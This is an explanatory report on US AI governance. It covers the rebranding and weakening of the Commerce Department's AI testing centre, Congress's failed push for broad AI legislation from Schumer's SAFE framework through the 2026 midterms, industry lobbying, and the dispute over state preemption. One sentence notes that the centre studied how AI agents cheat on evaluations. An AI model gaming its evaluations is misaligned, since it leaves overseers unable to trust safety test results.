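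CAISI also became responsible for opposing foreign regulation of American technology that the administration considered burdensome. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) contrasted this with how Kelly described the institute in March 2024, when she emphasised reducing the risks of models and helping people tell synthetic content from real content.

The testing agreements continued after the change of name. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which remained in force. Five leading American developers had agreed to testing, up from two in 2024.

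A month later CAISI's position looked weaker. Trump's June order on access to advanced models did not mention it. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that people would ask whether the administration was reducing CAISI's role or redefining it (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). The White House replied that many agencies were contributing to its AI policy.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relying on The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials also thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

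CAISI's leadership was also unstable. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and stepped down three months later, the second leadership change in that time, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI, a Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop.

CAISI changed its name again that autumn. On 29 September, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order contained no claim that any model had passed a test of superintelligence.

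### Did the testing survive?

When Lutnick announced the centre's first name change, FedScoop judged that its main role would stay "more or less the same", and much of what has happened since supports that view. In November 2026, the centre's official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of dangers to national security. The dangers it names, which are cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, also appeared in the voluntary commitments. The centre has also studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations, which directly affects how reliable the tests Henshall wrote about are.

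Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, argued that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory because it promised to apply national security standards without letting them limit innovators. The centre's current tasks partly support his view. They include comparing American and rival systems, looking for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models and securing American dominance of international standards. They retain little of Kelly's interest in synthetic content or of the voluntary commitments' attention to wider social risks.

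On this evidence, the technical work survived better than the public's access to it. In 2024 anyone could read the institute's findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The instruction to stop publishing put that practice in doubt but did not end publication altogether, as the centre later released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had launched in mid-June. That assessment is useful, but it does not help Americans judge the models that most of them use.

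The centre's influence is also uncertain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, noted that Fall had held technical meetings with Anthropic during the government's response to Mythos, but that cabinet members and White House staff had shaped the decisions. Although bills in Congress proposed to define the centre's role, no law did, so each administration was free to change it. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

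## What did he report about Congress, and why did no broad AI law follow?

Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, who controlled which bills came to a vote, presented a plan for AI legislation in a speech on 21 June 2023. Asked how soon Congress could pass a law, he said "months would be the proper timeline". Congress has still not passed a broad AI law. Henshall covered the attempt from Schumer's speech until the spring of 2024, when little time remained before the presidential election.

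### The SAFE Innovation Framework

Schumer called his plan the SAFE Innovation Framework, after security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability. Most of it was a list of goals. In TIME two days later, Henshall wrote that explainability came closest to a concrete policy and examined whether developers could provide it. Schumer wanted people to be able to ask why an AI system had chosen one answer over another, for instance in a decision about bail.

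Developers could partly do this with simple systems. Software tools can show a rejected loan applicant which factors counted most, but one tool may identify the applicant's credit score and another their income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was still fairly hopeful because specialists had learned which tools suited which systems.

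Language models were much harder to explain, because their parameters need not match any idea a person would recognise. Asking a model for its reasons does not solve the problem. Researchers from New York University and the AI companies Cohere and Anthropic asked two models whether a Christian or a Muslim seen running from the scene had probably planted a bomb. The models tended to choose the Muslim, and their explanations did not mention bias. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to label the artificial neurons in a much smaller model and found some that seemed to match recognisable concepts. But Sara Hooker, who ran Cohere's nonprofit research lab, compared such methods to "tea leaf reading".

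Henshall saw three possible outcomes if Congress required explanations from every system. Strict enforcement could drive language models off the market. Regulators could exempt less risky uses or enforce the law only in part, as Hooker thought had happened with Europe's data privacy law. Or researchers could find a technical solution, as Schumer hoped.

None of these happened, because Congress never imposed the requirement. By May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (Schumer and three colleagues) was only asking committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary".

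### The second Insight Forum

Schumer used his closed AI Insight Forums to look for agreement. At the first, in September 2023, he asked who thought some sort of legislation was necessary, and everyone raised their hands, including the heads of most of the large technology companies. Henshall's TIME article of 25 October covered the second forum, which had 21 guests and focused on innovation. Schumer asked whether AI innovation would need significant federal funding, and Venkatasubramanian, who was there, said everyone raised their hands again.

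The questions were so broad that someone who wanted the government to license AI models and someone who wanted only light rules could both say yes to "some sort of legislation".

Max Tegmark is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. He told Henshall that Congress now had to "walk the walk" and pass laws. Tegmark had tried to raise what he called a "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence", but another guest shut him down. He compared that attitude to climate denial.

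The senators were more specific about money. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said AI development would need $8 billion the next year, $16 billion the year after and $32 billion in the third year. The figures came from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

Henshall then described the rival proposals in Congress, which differed most over rules for AI in general:

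- One would make companies disclose the sources of their training data and watermark what their systems produced.
- Another would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to obtain a licence, accept independent audits and take legal responsibility for harm. This matches a framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had published in September.
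- A "light touch" bill would let companies certify for themselves that their systems were safe.

He also listed narrower bills. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would require a disclaimer on political adverts containing AI-generated images or video, and another bill would make the health department assess biological risks from AI. The CREATE AI Act would give academic researchers computing power and data. Two more bills would keep foreign science graduates in the country and retrain American workers.

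Klon Kitchen of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, thought Senate leaders could pick from these bills to build a package. Divyansh Kaushik compared the process to that of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which also began with an announcement by Schumer and Republican senator Todd Young. But that law took years, and Kitchen expected the presidential election to make ambitious legislation much harder in 2024. He predicted "incremental, narrow fixes".

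Three months later Young said it was "fair to say" that the Senate would produce several bills instead of one, according to The Washington Times (2024). Kitchen had allowed for one exception, that a serious case of AI-generated disinformation might push lawmakers to act. In January 2024 a robocall imitating Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The Federal Communications Commission responded under an existing law, but Congress did not pass a new one.

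### The House task force

The House of Representatives acted on AI later than the Senate, partly because of the turmoil after Republican rebels removed Speaker Kevin McCarthy in October 2023. On 20 February 2024, its leaders set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair.

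Henshall drew on interviews and statements from eight task force members for TIME's *How a New Bipartisan Task Force Is Thinking About Artificial Intelligence*. The only worry all eight shared was that deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, sound or video) would affect elections. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat studying for a master's degree in machine learning, wanted the group to consider the danger of human extinction even if the chance was one in a thousand. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, thought this risk drew attention away from harm AI was already doing.

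Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, described a more practical obstacle. He had once counted seven committees that claimed some part of information technology, "which means we have no committees", because none worked on it full time. He hoped the task force could get around this.

Beyer was "very optimistic" that Congress would put meaningful legislation on Biden's desk that year. Henshall was more cautious and wrote that the members would need to move quickly, before the election became Washington's focus. The task force published its report on 17 December, six weeks after the election, when Biden had only a month left in office. The report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024).

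### What companies said in private

In *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, the print version of his 30 April article, Henshall (2024) reported that 451 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022. The figures came from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. The longer online version added that 334 of the 451 had not lobbied on AI before.

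OpenSecrets searched lobbying disclosure forms for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so its count partly reflects existing lobbyists taking up AI. Two congressional staffers told Henshall they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but everyone now wanted to talk about AI.

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, spent $80,000. The companies' totals cover all their lobbying, and Henshall noted that nobody could separate out the AI share.

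Henshall's most serious finding came from staffers and advocates, who told him that the companies tended to argue for voluntary or very permissive rules in private meetings. One staffer said that companies would "push back" on anything mandatory. In public, their executives had called for regulation, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had even supported federal licensing.

These sources were mostly anonymous, and the article includes no reply from the companies. Kaushik, who had moved to Beacon Global Strategies, partly defended the companies. He said most companies tried to strengthen national security or the economy when they lobbied, although "the bottom line is important".

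Later events fit the staffers' account. In March 2025 The New York Times' *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* reported that technology companies had changed course since Trump's return and were asking for less regulation. Some executives may have changed their minds after the election, but any who already preferred light rules would also have found it easier to say so under a president who agreed.

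### The Senate roadmap

Schumer, Rounds, Young and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, published their roadmap on 15 May 2024. Henshall does not appear to have written an article about it.

The senators were most definite about spending. They wanted Congress to raise funding for non-defence AI innovation to "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible. Rounds had mentioned that level after the second forum. Jalonick (2024), writing for the Associated Press, reported the request as $32 billion over three years, but the roadmap gives it as an annual figure.

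The senators mostly asked committees to consider, explore or develop regulation. They supported a comprehensive privacy law and favoured rules based on what AI systems can do. But they left committees to decide when the government should require tests before a model's release, and whether developers needed new liability standards. They also asked committees to work out "when, or if" export controls should apply to powerful AI systems. Congress did not settle the question of export controls, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's models on its own authority.

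IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised the roadmap. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* described it as carefully balancing AI's benefits and risks. Schumer denied that he was "kicking the ball down the road", according to The Hill. He said committees had always been the next step and predicted that a good number of them would produce bills the Senate could pass that year.

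Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected responses in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* and found that most civil society groups were critical. Venkatasubramanian had been "pleasantly surprised" by business support for regulation at the second forum, but now felt "disappointment and sadness". He thought the senators had paid only lip service to civil rights and accountability. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called the forums a "stalling tactic". Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted the word "bias" three times in the document, twice in the appendix.

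Schumer's point about committees was reasonable, since they normally draft Senate legislation. But after nearly a year of briefings and forums, the senators had not chosen between the licensing and self-certification plans that Henshall had described in October.

### What Congress passed

Committees did approve some bills that summer. One, the Future of AI Innovation Act, had bipartisan and industry support and would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that a few Republicans, including Ted Cruz, kept measures like this out of larger bills that Congress had to pass. Cruz saw them as an extension of Biden's regulatory approach. Schumer said he and the Republican speaker of the House had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election.

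None of the bills Henshall listed in October 2023 had become law when that Congress ended in January 2025, and none appears to have become law since. Congress also did not provide the $32 billion a year. The National Science Foundation started a pilot version of the research resource in the CREATE AI Act, but it did so under Biden's executive order.

The laws that did pass were narrow, as Kitchen had expected. The clearest example is the Take It Down Act, which the House passed 409 to 2 and Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In December 2025 Congress also used its annual defence bill to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and other advanced technologies.

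### The dispute over state laws

State legislatures acted without waiting for Congress, and Henshall reported in October 2023 that they had introduced 191 AI bills that year, a 440% increase. By 2025, many Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI.

Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. Supporters of preemption argued that differing state rules would burden American companies and help China. Opponents objected to removing state protections with no federal law to replace them.

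In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The proposal divided Senate Republicans for weeks. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Cruz, abandoned it and then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). House leaders tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. Trump then issued his executive order against state AI laws.

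In June 2026 Obernolte, the former chair of the task force, and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan offered a compromise. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that their draft bill would override state AI laws for three years and put existing federal programmes into law. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

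### Why no broad law passed

The election calendar, which Kitchen emphasised, explains much of why no broad AI law passed in 2024. When the roadmap appeared, Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024) already warned that the Senate had few opportunities left for votes. But no broad law passed in 2025 either, though it was not an election year for Congress.

Lobbying probably mattered too. In September 2024 ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI had advanced. Yet the Future of AI Innovation Act failed despite industry support, as did the proposed ban on state laws, which many technology companies wanted. Demand Progress (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argued in a letter to Schumer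 that these companies are powerful in private but tend to lose open votes. On that view, lobbying works mainly by keeping bills from reaching a vote. This is plausible but hard to test, because bills also stall for many other reasons.

Disagreement about the risks seems to have been the larger obstacle. Tegmark wanted Congress to stop a race towards superintelligence, Jacobs was more concerned about present harms, and Cruz objected even to a bill that would put a testing body into law. Lawmakers acted quickly on sexual deepfakes, where almost everyone agreed on the harm and the remedy. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, September 2026) still described members as "all over the map", even within their own parties. Senate rules made this worse because most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome opposition.

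Competition with China helped unite senators behind more spending. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat on the House task force, told TIME that America should set the rules before China did, while opponents of regulation argued that rules would slow American companies in that competition. The rivalry cannot have been decisive on its own, since Congress did not provide the $32 billion meant to keep the country ahead.

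*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) also blames Schumer's closed forums, arguing that without public hearings, the press and the public had little understanding of the proposals or of the need to act. This argument is only partly convincing, because other senators held public hearings on AI in 2023, including the one where Altman asked for regulation.

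### After the 2026 midterms

Pressure on Congress grew during 2026. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that in September Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing three years earlier, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. But News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure with a plausible chance before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

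Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

AI has become an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reported that Van Hollen wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and legal liability for developers. John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained in a letter to both men that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed a select committee on AI, which might ease the problem of divided responsibility that Foster had described to Henshall. Hickenlooper also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which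 AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves.

Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Under the current rules, they would need at least four Republican votes to pass most legislation, and Trump could still veto it.
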